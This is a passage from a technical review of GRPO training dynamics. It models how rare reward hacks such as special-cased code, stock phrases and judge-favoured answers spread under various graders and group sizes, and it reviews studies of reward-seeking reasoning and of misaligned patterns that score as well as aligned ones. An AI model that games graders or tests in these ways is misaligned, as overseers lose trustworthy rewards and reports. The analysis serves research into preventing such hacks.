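Individual runs vary around the average. With one group of 16 per update and η = 0.1, each group with a lone hack raises the hack's log-odds by 0.024, so doubling its frequency takes about 29 such groups. Over a period in which 29 are expected, the actual number varies by about √29, or 19%, and the time to double varies by a similar amount. With η = 1, three groups are enough, and the timing depends mostly on chance. Averaging each update over 64 groups gives each success 1/64 as much weight, so each doubling takes many more successes and the frequency rises more smoothly.

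Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a real network needs. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a locked chest, usually works. Sometimes the rule has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, opens the chest. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how rare switching was by varying how often the pre-training games showed a timely switch. They then trained the models with the mean-only version of GRPO, usually for 200 updates of 512 attempts each. Switching is a legitimate solution here, but GRPO reinforces it the same way it would reinforce a hack, because both are rare behaviors that earn reward.

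The predictor is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If each attempt at a problem has probability q of doing both, a group of G attempts adds 1 − (1−q)^G to this number, which is summed over all groups in the run. Across 400 runs, the probability that the model learned to switch was 10% at about 10 expected successful groups, 50% at about 35, and 90% at about 80.

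At a winning probability of 0.001 and G = 16, getting 35 successful groups takes about 2,200 groups, or 34 batches of 64. The figure of 35 is specific to that puzzle and training setup. Lower learning rates, or plain gradient steps instead of AdamW, increased the number of successful groups needed two- to threefold. Dividing by the standard deviation or adding a strong KL penalty increased it about one and a half times.

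In one condition, the switch appeared in one of 232 relevant decisions in the pre-training games, and no run learned it with the usual budget. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. So a behavior that isn't learned in a short run may only need a longer run.

Luck in the number of successful groups cannot explain all of the spread. A run with an expected count of 10 successful groups will almost never get 35 by chance, yet one run in ten took off at that level. Early successes raise the chance of later ones, and runs with the same expected count can differ in how much they learn from each success.

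The average formulas also do poorly at predicting the effect of group size. With the total number of attempts fixed and the switch at its most frequent, nine runs in ten learned to switch when each group had 4 or 16 attempts, but only three in ten did with groups of 64 and one in ten with groups of 256. The mean-only formula predicts almost no difference. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues reason that a second winner in a group adds little because the group already points toward the hammer, but under a mean-only baseline, two winners in a large group push nearly twice as hard as one. Clustering is a more likely reason. Runs with larger groups see fewer problems, so the same number of successes arrives in fewer bursts, and more runs get too few early on for switching to start growing. AdamW limits how far a burst can move the weights, which could add to the effect, but it can't be the whole cause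 because counting groups also predicted takeoff best under plain gradient steps.

### Sampling drift and effective population size

Some behaviors spread or decline without affecting the reward. Suppose half of a model's correct solutions use a "for" loop and half use a "while" loop, and both pass equally often. If the "for" loops in a batch happen to score above their groups' averages, the update makes "for" loops more likely.

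In standard GRPO, the squared advantages in a group with mixed rewards average 1. If n is the number of rollouts in the batch and most groups are mixed, the random change in a neutral behavior's log-odds has a variance of about

η² p(1−p)/n

per update. A selective advantage g adds a steady change of ηgp(1−p). Doubling the learning rate doubles the steady change but quadruples the variance, so the strength of selection relative to noise depends on gn/η.

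Biologists describe the strength of drift by an effective population size, the size of an ideal Wright–Fisher population that would drift equally fast. If time is rescaled so that selection proceeds at the same speed for any learning rate, the corresponding quantity in GRPO scales as n/η, where n is the batch size and η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore suppresses drift as much as doubling the batch size, but selection then needs twice as many updates to change the policy by the same amount.

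### Kimura's formula and the softmax

The geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for the fixation probability in 1962. For a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene, a variant with frequency p and a small fitness advantage s reaches fixation with probability

u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

As s approaches zero, this becomes p, the result for neutral variants. In the flask of 1,000 bacteria, a single carrier with a 5% advantage has a 9.5% chance of taking over. Most useful new variants disappear while still rare.

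Replacing Ns with gn/η in the formula gives misleading fixation probabilities. With n = 1,024, g = 2 and η = 0.1, fixation would be almost certain from p = 0.001, but would have a 34% chance from p = 0.00001 and only a 4% chance from p = 0.000001. These figures wrongly imply that most of the rarest hacks would be lost by chance during training.

For a softmax policy, it does not. Kimura's formula assumes Wright–Fisher noise, in which the frequency itself changes with a variance of p(1−p)/N per generation. In GRPO the noise enters through the logits. A small change in log-odds changes the frequency by p(1−p) times as much, so the variance picks up that factor squared and becomes

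η² [p(1−p)]³/n

Rad and colleagues include this conversion in their equation for the average change but overlook it in the noise. They calculate the covariance of the score, which is the noise in the logits, and then add noise of that shape directly to the probabilities. At p = 0.001, this makes the variance of the frequency about a million times too large and a typical random step about a thousand times too large. Their adjustable constant for the speed of diffusion cannot correct the error, because the error depends on p.

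*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) also models batch noise with Wright–Fisher terms, whose variance is p(1−p) divided by the batch size. This form of variance would suit the natural gradient, which divides out a behavior's rarity and so amplifies its noise. It also suits the text recursion that Riis studied, in which sampled text replaces the old corpus, and a word missing from a fully regenerated corpus cannot return.

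Losing a behavior from a softmax policy is much harder. In the model with one logit, a group without the hack does not change the hack's log-odds, because all the other rollouts have the same gradient and their advantages add up to zero. The log-odds fall only when the hack appears and scores below its group's average. A hack that always passes never scores below average, so its log-odds stay constant between appearances and never fall.

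A hack that sometimes fails can become less common by chance, but rarely by much. Selection and noise variance in the log-odds both contain the factor p(1−p), where p is the hack's probability, so their ratio does not depend on how rare the hack is. For small steps, the probability that the log-odds ever fall by d below their starting value is e^(−2gnd/η). With n = 1,024 rollouts, η = 0.1 and a selective advantage of only g = 0.01, the probability that they ever fall by 0.1 is about one in a billion. For a neutral behavior with probability 0.001, chance alone would take about 100 million updates to move the log-odds by 1.

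Proofs about simpler algorithms support the same conclusion. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that softmax policy gradient with sampled actions and a constant learning rate converges to the best action without any added noise control. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that this happens with probability 1 for any constant learning rate. The proof depends on showing that the algorithm does not get stuck sampling only one action forever. Both results concern the limit of infinite time, so they rule out permanently losing the best action, but learning could still stall for longer than any real training run.

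Large learning rates can cause such stalls when several actions compete, because a few lucky samples may move the policy far toward an inferior action. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the total loss from choosing inferior actions when the learning rate is small enough. The largest rate this allows is proportional to the square of the smallest reward gap between the best action and another, divided by the largest such gap. If the smallest gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 while the largest stays the same, the allowed rate falls a hundredfold. Lattimore thinks a better proof is unlikely to replace the square with a linear dependence, because of a lower bound for the continuous-time version.

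### Drift among passing answers

Drift occurs only when rewards differ within a group, so a group in which every rollout passes does not change the mix of "for" and "while" loops. GRPO therefore causes less drift on a prompt as the model fails on it less often.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* describes GRPO as neutral among correct answers on average, with noise still moving the policy among them until one answer or a small subset dominates. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model without a KL penalty, GRPO eventually collapses onto a single answer. With finite groups, the failure rate eventually falls roughly as 1/t, so mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, keep occurring, but their total grows only as the logarithm of time. As many occur between updates 10,000 and 100,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000.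 The collapse can therefore take far longer than a Wright–Fisher equation suggests.

Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, groups with nearly unanimous rewards still cause drift. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* points out that the sum of the squared advantages is the same for every group with any variation in reward. A group with one failure and 15 passes therefore carries as much total weight as an even split. With graded rewards, even a tiny difference has this effect. If 15 rollouts score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the higher-scoring rollout gets the same advantage as a single pass among 15 failures. If the extra 0.01 is grading noise, the trainer reinforces whatever that rollout happened to contain.

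### Updates that miss the behavior

So far, groups without the hack have not changed its probability. They can change it when the model has several ways to pass, each with its own logit, because a group can then reinforce the common ones even when the rare one is absent.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. Let q be the total probability of passing on a prompt, and let p be the probability of one rare kind of passing answer, which is part of q. A group produces an update but misses the rare answer with probability

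(1−p)^G − (q−p)^G − (1−q)^G

The first term is the probability that no rollout shows the rare answer. The other two remove the groups that produce no update, either because every rollout passes in some other way or because every rollout fails. Plyusov and colleagues write about rare correct answers, but the formula also applies to a hack, since only the grader's verdict matters.

When the probability of passing is q = 0.5 and the probability of the rare answer is p = 0.001, half of all groups of 2 produce an update but don't contain the rare answer. This share is 87% for groups of 4, peaks at 98.8% for groups of 10, and then falls to 94% for groups of 64 and 36% for groups of 1,024. It is highest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often have equal rewards, and so produce no update, while very large groups usually contain the rare answer. The peak moves to larger groups as either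 the rare answer or passing becomes less likely. In training runs, Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern in how many problems a model could solve in 256 attempts.

In a simplified version of the update, unsampled answers can lose probability in two ways. When the sampled answers earn positive reward overall, the update lowers the logits of unsampled answers. Raising the logits of some answers also lowers the probability of the rest, because the softmax makes all probabilities add up to 1. So the total probability of passing can rise while the probability of an unsampled correct answer falls.

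Only the second mechanism applies to the GRPO update used here. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so the logits of unsampled answers do not move. Suppose there is one common passing answer with probability c, one failing answer with probability f, and a rare hack. Each group that does not sample the hack raises the common answer's logit and lowers the failing answer's logit by equal amounts. The hack's probability therefore stays proportional to √(cf), so it rises slightly while f > c and falls once c > f.

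If passes and failures start out equally common and failures drop to 1%, a hack that the trainer never samples falls to 20% of its starting frequency, for example from 0.001 to 0.0002. By then, every sample passes in 85% of groups of 16. These groups produce no update because their rewards are all the same, so training has removed most of the reward differences that could make the hack rarer or more common.

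Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed a smaller loss. In the conditions where switching was too rare for any run to learn it, training reduced the hammer's probability by between a quarter and a half of its original value. The loss had little lasting effect. When they continued training from runs that had not learned the switch, 21 of 30 then learned it, compared with 9 of 10 runs that started from the original model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

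## Theory with competitors: reward variance and other ways to earn the reward

What a hack gains under GRPO depends on how well the other rollouts in its group do.

### How honest success sets the gap

Suppose the hack always passes, honest attempts pass at a rate q, and the hack is too rare to affect the group's statistics. The mean reward is then q and the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)), so the selective advantage is

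g = (1−q)/√(q(1−q)) = √((1−q)/q)

With a mean-only baseline, the gap is 1−q. The takeover times below are in units of 1/η and assume a one-logit policy, unlimited groups and a constant q.

| Honest success q | g | g in groups of 16 | Takeover from 0.001, standard GRPO | Takeover from 0.001, mean-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 2.56 | 346 | 1,130 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1,010 | 2,030 |
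| 90% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 3,030 | 10,100 |

Small groups are only a slight disadvantage here, because regular honest passes keep the true standard deviation of the reward well above zero and the group's estimate fairly close to it.

The pressure toward a hack can be stronger than a dataset's average pass rate suggests. If half the prompts have a q of 10% and half have 90%, the average g is 1.67, compared with 1 if every prompt had a q of 50%. Nine tenths of that average comes from the prompts at 10%.

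The gap g also shrinks as the model improves. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that most advantages shrank toward zero as GRPO raised accuracy. The advantage of a hack that passes shrinks too. If honest success rises from 10% to 90% during a run, g falls ninefold, so a hack that has not spread by then grows much more slowly.

### Graded rewards and noise

The same definition of g applies to graded rewards, such as the share of tests passed. If special-cased solutions score 1 and honest ones average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, g is 1.5.

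Noise from the grader increases the divisor. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as the answer's true quality plus noise, whose variances add. If d is the difference in mean reward, s the standard deviation of true quality and τ that of the noise, then

g = d/√(s² + τ²)

Grader noise as large as the spread in quality (0.2) lowers g from 1.5 to 1.06, and noise three times as large lowers it to 0.47. With a mean-only baseline, the average push toward the hack stays at 0.3 regardless of noise, which only makes the updates more erratic.

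Honest improvements lose the same share of their advantage, so a noisy grader does not protect against hacks. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that a lower bound on the noise in a normalized update grows as the prompt's reward variance shrinks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, dropping the division raised a model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6% when a learned model supplied the rewards, but made little difference on math problems with exact 0/1 grading.

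Low reward variance within a group makes small exploits valuable. If all the essays in a group score close to 8 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a stock phrase that adds 0.2 points has a g of 2, the same as for special-casing on a problem that honest attempts solve 20% of the time. Differences between prompts don't matter, because the trainer subtracts each group's mean.

Many trainers add several rewards before normalizing, and *Decomposer* (2026) warns that the components with the highest variance can then dominate. Suppose correctness earns 0 or 1 with even odds, and a formatting trick earns another 0.1. The trick's g is only about 0.2, because the 0.1 is divided by a standard deviation of about 0.5, which comes almost entirely from correctness.

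*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward component separately before adding them, to preserve distinctions that the summed reward blurs. This also increases the trick's advantage. If one rollout in a group of 16 uses the trick, its formatting advantage is 3.87. With a weight of 0.1, this contributes 0.39, about twice what the trick would get from the summed reward.

### Letting honest attempts improve

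The calculations so far treat honest attempts as a single type with a fixed pass rate, so training can only shift probability between honest attempts and the hack. In practice, training also raises the pass rate of honest attempts. To include this, let a be the probability of a correct honest answer, b that of an incorrect one and p that of the hack, each with its own logit. Correct answers and hacks earn 1 and incorrect answers earn 0, so the mean reward is 1−b.

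With a mean-only baseline, the average update changes each logit by η times the type's probability times its advantage:

- Hack: ηpb
- Correct answer: ηab
- Incorrect answer: −ηb(1−b)

Under a softmax, the logarithm of a type's probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change over all types. For a very rare hack, the change in its own logit is negligible and the average is about ηab(a−b). The result is

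dp/dt ≈ η · p · a · b · (b−a)

A rare hack therefore grows at first only if honest attempts succeed less than half the time. Its relative growth rate peaks at 0.096η per update when honest attempts succeed 21% of the time, falls to zero at 50%, and reaches −0.072η per update at 90%.

The hack's reward contributes almost nothing to its early growth. Failures lose probability faster than correct answers gain it, and any rare answer whose logit stays the same receives some of the difference. As with unsampled answers, the hack's probability stays roughly proportional to √(ab). If it starts at 0.001 on a problem with 10% honest success, it rises to about 0.0017 when successes and failures are equally common, returns to 0.001 at 90% success and drops to about 0.0003 at 99%.

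The comparison with correct answers is simpler. Subtracting their logit changes gives

d log(p/a)/dt = ηb(p−a)

so the hack loses ground to the correct answer whenever it is the rarer of the two, even though both earn full reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive this equation from the same three logits. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all three logit changes by the same factor, so with unlimited groups, standard GRPO follows the same path at a different speed.

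Whether the hack takes over depends on the starting frequencies. If the hack starts out rarer than the correct answer, its logit can rise by at most −log(1 − p0/a0) during training, where p0 and a0 are the starting probabilities of the hack and the correct answer. With p0 = 0.001 and a0 = 0.1, this limit is about 0.01, so the hack never takes over. With the same baseline and initial pass rate, however, the one-logit model predicts takeover after 1,130/η.

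### Hacks that work on many prompts

Which prediction is more accurate depends on how much of the hack carries over from one prompt to another. Suppose 1,000 prompts share one logit for the hack, but each has its own logits for its correct and incorrect answers. An update that averages over all the prompts raises the hack's logit by ηpb and each correct answer's logit by ηab/1,000. The hack's logit rises faster than the correct answers' logits when p exceeds a/1,000. At p = 0.001 and a = 0.1, it rises ten times as fast.

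Special-casing fits this model fairly well, because the same chain of "if" statements works on both a primes problem and a sorting problem, while a correct solution to one doesn't solve the other. But honest programming skill also transfers between problems, so real training should fall somewhere between the two models.

Moya and colleagues give a general condition that covers both. Let s_H, s_C and s_F be the average gradients of log-probability for hacks, correct answers and failures, and let h be the share of passing answers that are hacks. This share grows under the plain policy gradient exactly when

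(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_F) + h‖s_H − s_C‖² > 0

The first term, called correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the direction in weight space that favors correct answers over failures also favors hacks over correct answers. The second term, hack bias, is never negative and, for given gradients, grows with h. With three separate logits, the condition holds only if hacks make up more than half of all passing answers. With 1,000 prompts sharing the hack's logit, the threshold drops to 1 in 1,001.

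The condition applies only to the current policy, because the gradients change during training. Correct answers can become more common even as hacks do. In the three-logit model, if 40% of answers are hacks, 20% are correct and 40% fail, hacks and correct answers both grow at the expense of failures. If 80% are hacks, 10% are correct and 10% fail, hacks grow at the expense of correct answers too.

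### Winner-take-all among passing answers

Rad and colleagues extend the equations to any number of correct answers. If yᵢ is answer i's share of all correct answers, then

dyᵢ/dt = κ · yᵢ · (yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²)

where κ is positive as long as the grader is informative (J > 0) and some answers still fail. An answer gains share if its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, that sum is 34.5%, so the top two both gain at first. As the leader grows, the sum rises past the runner-up's share, and the runner-up starts to lose. In the limit, the answer that started out most common takes everything.

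Barzdukas and colleagues also prove, for their mixtures, that the ratio between two equally rewarded behaviors keeps moving in favor of the initially more common one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that the expected change in the log-ratio is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities. GRPO still occasionally samples an answer whose probability is far below 1/G, so their claim that such an answer cannot recover is too strong.

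A hack that always passes gets the same reward as a correct answer, so the same equation applies. The hack competes with each type of correct answer separately, which can work in its favor. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, split evenly among 200 solutions at 0.05% each. A single special-casing recipe at 0.1% is then the most common passing answer, and in this model it takes over. In a real network, 200 similar programs may behave more like one type, because an update that makes one of them more likely also makes the others more likely.

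Under the replicator equation, two types with equal fitness keep the same ratio, so a hack at 0.1% alongside correct answers at 10% stays a hundred times rarer than they are. As failures disappear, the hack rises to about 1% and stays there. Under the softmax policy gradient, by contrast, the hack eventually shrinks toward zero.

Methods that keep a model's answers diverse can cancel this effect. Lochab and colleagues propose a penalty that pushes the policy toward equal probabilities for all answers the grader accepts, which made solutions more varied on math benchmarks. Because their method amplifies underrepresented passing answers, it would also amplify an undetected hack that starts at one attempt in a thousand.

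### Why a good average grader is not enough

The grader in the earlier example passes 90% of correct answers, 5% of ordinary wrong answers and every special-cased wrong answer. Its J is 0.85 only while special-casing is rare. J falls to about 0.38 when half of the wrong answers are special-cased, and reaches zero when 89% are. Measuring J at the start therefore gives no warning, because J turns negative only after the hack has spread.

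In this example, the hack also earns the highest reward, since the grader gives correct answers only 0.9 on average. Winner-take-all dynamics therefore keep correct answers dominant only temporarily. Suppose no ordinary failures are left, so that 99.9% of answers are correct and 0.1% are hacks, and each type has its own logit. The hack then takes over after about 5,060/η steps with a mean-only baseline, or about 1,500/η steps if the trainer also divides by the standard deviation.

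Rad and colleagues' training runs did not test their theory in this case. They flipped the grader's verdicts at random, so no type of wrong answer reliably earned more reward than the others.

Moya and colleagues prove that the rewards, probabilities and gradients recorded during training have the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are hacks, because the update doesn't depend on correctness. Finding the hacks therefore takes outside information, such as an audit of accepted answers.

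### Rewards that compare answers within a group

Open-ended writing has no unit tests, so some trainers ask a judge model to compare rollouts from the same group. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) ranks long-form answers in several rounds of small contests, which takes 21 judge calls per query instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. When the reward comes from such comparisons, an answer's fitness depends on which other answers are common.

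Suppose an answer's reward is the share of groupmates it beats, and the judge always prefers a hack to an honest answer and picks at random between two hacks. When hacks have frequency p, a hack wins 1 − p/2 of its comparisons on average and an honest answer wins 1/2 − p/2. Both rates fall as the hack spreads, but they always differ by one half. The average reward stays at one half, so the reward curve is flat while the hack takes over.

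Better honest answers don't reduce the hack's advantage either, as long as the judge still ranks the hack first. If the judge ranks 16 answers consistently, their win rates are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so a lone hack in first place always gets an advantage of 1.63. With pass/fail grading, by contrast, its g would fall to 0.33 once honest attempts passed 90% of the time.

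Comparative rewards also break the usual justification for subtracting the group mean. Normally, one answer has no effect on its groupmates' rewards, so subtracting their average reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that otherwise the expected mean-only update follows an answer's own reward plus α times its effect on its groupmates' total reward, where

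α = −1/(G−1)

Raising the group's average reward would require α = +1. Because α is negative, GRPO favors answers that lower their groupmates' rewards. Gao and colleagues compare this with selection in small populations, where success depends on doing better than the other members, so harming them can help.

No policy can change the average win rate, so the true gradient of that average is zero. GRPO still reinforces winning and amplifies it by a factor of G/(G−1).

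A bonus for differing from the rest of the group is distorted in the opposite direction. An answer that duplicates another loses part of its bonus and reduces the other answer's bonus by the same amount. With G = 2 the two losses cancel and the bonus has no effect. The bonus has only 1/3 of its proper weight in groups of 4 and 3/7 in groups of 8. Gao and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model that chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus the bonus. The theory predicted that the best option's share would settle at 100%, 87.5% and 79.2% for groups of 2, 4 and 8, and the trained policies came very close to these values. Maximizing the average reward would have given the best option a 54% share.

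Models can also hack diversity bonuses. In one experiment from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, answers to math problems received more reward for containing four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group. The model often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Its average first-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO.

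A bonus for rarity can also help an ordinary hack. Suppose special-cased and correct solutions both always pass, each type has its own logit, and a small bonus rewards a solution for differing from others in its group. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that in groups of three or more, the two types settle at equal shares, however rare the hack was at the start. In groups of two, the bonus has no effect, and whichever type was more common at the start takes over.

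## Simulations of small policies

The equations for competing answers describe an average path. Simulations with finite groups show how far individual runs deviate from this average, and simulations with many prompts show how training on one prompt changes the answers to another.

### A hack against an honest attempt

In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published a toy model with one prompt and three actions, each with its own logit. Its updates use the leave-one-out baseline. In one version, a hack always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and the third action always fails.

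Geodesic first trained the policy with the exact gradient, which has no sampling noise. When the hack and the honest attempt started out equally common, the policy moved to the hack. When the hack started out much rarer, the policy learned the honest attempt first and turned toward the hack only after much longer training.

The two logits explain the turn. Let p be the frequency of the hack, a that of the honest attempt and R the average reward. Each update raises the hack's logit by ηp(1−R) and the honest attempt's by ηa(0.8−R), so the hack gains on the honest attempt when

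p/a > (0.8−R)/(1−R)

While almost all attempts fail, R is close to 0, and the hack gains on the honest attempt only if it is at least 80% as common. At R = 0.6, the hack needs to be only half as common. Once R reaches 0.8, honest attempts are no better than average, so a hack of any frequency gains on them.

With these rewards, the starting frequencies determine which action the policy learns first, but the hack always overtakes the honest attempt eventually. If the hack starts at 0.1% and the honest attempt at 10%, the exact equations predict that the hack first drops to about 0.002% and overtakes the honest attempt after about 290,000/η updates. If there were no failing action and the honest attempt started at 99.9%, the hack would overtake it after only about 2,500/η updates. Most of the delay comes from the early phase, when the policy unlearns the failing action and the more common honest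 attempt gains nearly all of the failing action's probability.

Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. Geodesic ran the model with finite groups from several starting points. From some of these, the policy stayed honest under the exact gradient but ended up hacking in a fraction of the sampled runs with the same number of updates, because it happened to sample the hack early. Results varied less between runs with larger groups and lower learning rates, as the formula for sampling drift predicts.

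### When the reward cannot tell two behaviors apart

If two actions earn the same reward, their starting frequencies also determine which one wins, as in the winner-take-all equations. When the two start equally frequent, training with the exact gradient keeps them balanced, but sampled runs drift toward one or the other and then tend to stay there.

Geodesic applied this to motivations in another simulation, where the policy chooses between three "cognitive patterns". One usually fails the task. The other two, called aligned and misaligned, succeed equally often in training but act differently outside it. Three runs with different initial shares of these two had identical success curves in training, but only the run in which the aligned pattern started out more common behaved well outside training. Longer training would not change this, because both patterns earn the same reward.

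Geodesic lists larger numbers of actions as an open question. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a softmax policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size. They also measured what share of the correct actions' initial probability belonged to actions that had not become less likely. This share was nearly 100% with groups of about 131,000 rollouts and lowest at intermediate group sizes, which fits their formula for how often a group produces an update but misses a rare answer. They warn that these group sizes depend on the initial distribution and do not carry over to language models.

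### Mixtures of fixed policies

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that behave much like these toy policies. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions under one of two names. "Alice" answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time. They then ran GRPO with groups of 8 on A questions only, rewarding correct answers.

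Alice's share rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although they differed from the A questions only in their label. Training had mostly changed which policy the model used, rather than its ability to answer the questions.

A larger experiment had twenty policies, each answering on three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F raised the share of "ADF", the only policy that answers on all three, to nearly 100%. On any single prompt, ADF had no advantage over the nine other policies that answer on that prompt's label. If the model had learned a separate choice for each label, the most common of those ten policies would probably have won. ADF won because reinforcement on one label also made it more common on the other two.

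A third experiment started with less even shares of policies that answer questions up to a cutoff year and refuse later ones. The fine-tuning data contained 80% examples with a 2024 cutoff, 15% with 2025 and 5% with 2026. GRPO on questions labeled 2025 then rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, and the 2025 policy, which started out more common, reached 81%. Further training on 2026 questions rewarded only the 2026 policy, which reached 96%.

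Under the replicator equation, the ratio of the 2025 policy to the 2026 policy would have stayed at 3 to 1, so the 2025 policy's share could not have exceeded 75%. The observed share was slightly higher, at 81%, as the softmax equations predict. This is weak evidence, because the 3-to-1 ratio comes from the fine-tuning data and the model may not have matched it exactly. Barzdukas and colleagues also describe two ways of measuring a policy's share, one of which counts only the model's most likely answer to each question and so exaggerates the leading policy's share.

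These experiments resemble the toy model partly by design. The language model writes the policy's name at the start of its answer, so choosing a policy means choosing among a few tokens, each with its own logit. A variant without names, in which one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, gave a similar result. GRPO rewarded only the final answer. Training on the questions answered by the Chinese-language policy raised the share of Chinese reasoning from 42% to 97% on those questions and from 40% to 95% on the others.

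None of the experiments tests a very rare behavior. A policy with a 5% share appears in about a third of groups of 8, while a hack with a 0.1% share appears in fewer than one group in a hundred.

### A strategy that works in many environments

The ADF policy won because it worked on every label in training. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay with simulations, examines how far working in many situations can make up for a low starting frequency. Its example is reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model thinks about how its work will be graded and acts on that. Such reasoning can lead to honest answers as well as hacks.

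The model has a set of training environments, such as different kinds of programming task. In each one, it tracks how often the policy uses reward-seeking reasoning, how much reward the policy earns when it does, and how much it earns when it relies on local skills instead. All three quantities can increase with training, and each skill improves faster the more often the policy uses it. Progress in one environment can also transfer to others.

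In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over in one of two ways. It may start with a higher average reward and spread before the local skill catches up, or it may start with the same average reward and improve faster. A rare strategy usually fails to take over because the policy almost never uses it and trains almost entirely on the local skill.

Adding environments helps reward-seeking if it transfers between them and the local skills do not, because each local skill is reinforced only in its own environment while reward-seeking is reinforced in all of them. The essay defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. A log-log plot of critical diversity against starting frequency is nearly a straight line, so the relationship is approximately a power law.

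A simplified calculation shows where such a line can come from. Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.3 more than the local skill at first, and the gap closes steadily over 100/η updates. Suppose also that an update in one environment has a tenth of its effect in every other environment. With N environments, reward-seeking then grows 1 + (N−1)/10 times as fast as with one. To reach one half before the gap closes, under the softmax policy gradient with a mean-only baseline, it needs:

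| Starting frequency | Required speed-up | Number of environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 68 | 666 |
| 0.01% | 668 | 6,669 |

A strategy that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. Under the replicator equation, the same temporary gap would be enough in a single environment for any strategy with a starting frequency above about three in ten million. Many environments are therefore needed largely because a softmax policy reinforces rare behaviors slowly.

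The essay's more detailed simulations place environments at random points in a space of 4 or 100 dimensions, with more transfer between nearby environments. They also vary the starting frequencies and learning speeds. The lines have similar slopes in all versions. Their heights mean little because the essay rescales the distances to make the versions comparable.

The result depends on reward-seeking earning a higher average reward than the local skills and transferring at least as well. If the local skills transferred equally well in the calculation above, the gap would close faster by the same factor, and adding environments would make no difference. Arithmetic, for example, probably generalizes well too, as one reader of the essay commented.

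The essay also assumes that getting better at the task without reward-seeking does not make the model better at reward-seeking, which it calls "probably pretty unrealistic". A model that learns to program better could also write better exploits. The essay proposes testing such assumptions on language models whose skill gaps and transfer between skills are known. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) measures the pressures in actual training.

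### Prompts that pull each other toward one answer

A similar race between shared and separate parameters occurs when a model's reward comes from its own answers. Some training methods use no reference answers and instead reward the majority-vote answer in each group. This helps at first, but after long training the model may give the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this happens with large sets of problems but not with small ones.

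The model consists of N yes-or-no problems. The log-odds of "yes" on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all problems, and λ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could stand for a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

Majority voting makes each problem more confident in the answer it already favors. Since training is spread over N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the signal, so this sharpening slows down as N grows. The shared parameter collects the signal from all problems. While the problems are undecided, a small chance imbalance toward "yes" produces more "yes" majorities, which push v further in the same direction. This growth is proportional to λ² and does not depend on N. Confident problems resist the push, so the outcome depends on whether they become confident before v overwhelms them.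 The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ²h)

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and h is larger the less confident the problems are at the start.

In Ding's simulations, the model's initial confidence in its favored answer was 62%, and that answer was correct for 80% of problems. With groups of 3 and λ = 0.1, half of the runs collapsed at about 536 problems. This threshold was 5,750 problems for λ = 0.035 and 60 for λ = 0.28. In collapsed runs, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the model's reward for agreeing with itself rose to 0.999.

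Larger groups raised the threshold. The following figures are for standard GRPO with λ = 0.1.

| Group size | Confidence above which a problem resists the shared push | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 548 |
| 5 | 77% | 793 |
| 8 | 76% | 876 |
| 16 | 73% | 1,557 |

Going from 3 to 16 votes raised the threshold 2.8-fold. About a factor of 2 comes from the lower confidence at which a problem can resist, and the remaining 1.4 is consistent with the smaller random imbalance in larger groups. The number of problems per batch mattered less, with 16 times as many raising the threshold only 2.2-fold. The Adam optimizer raised it about ninefold compared with plain gradient steps at the same coupling.

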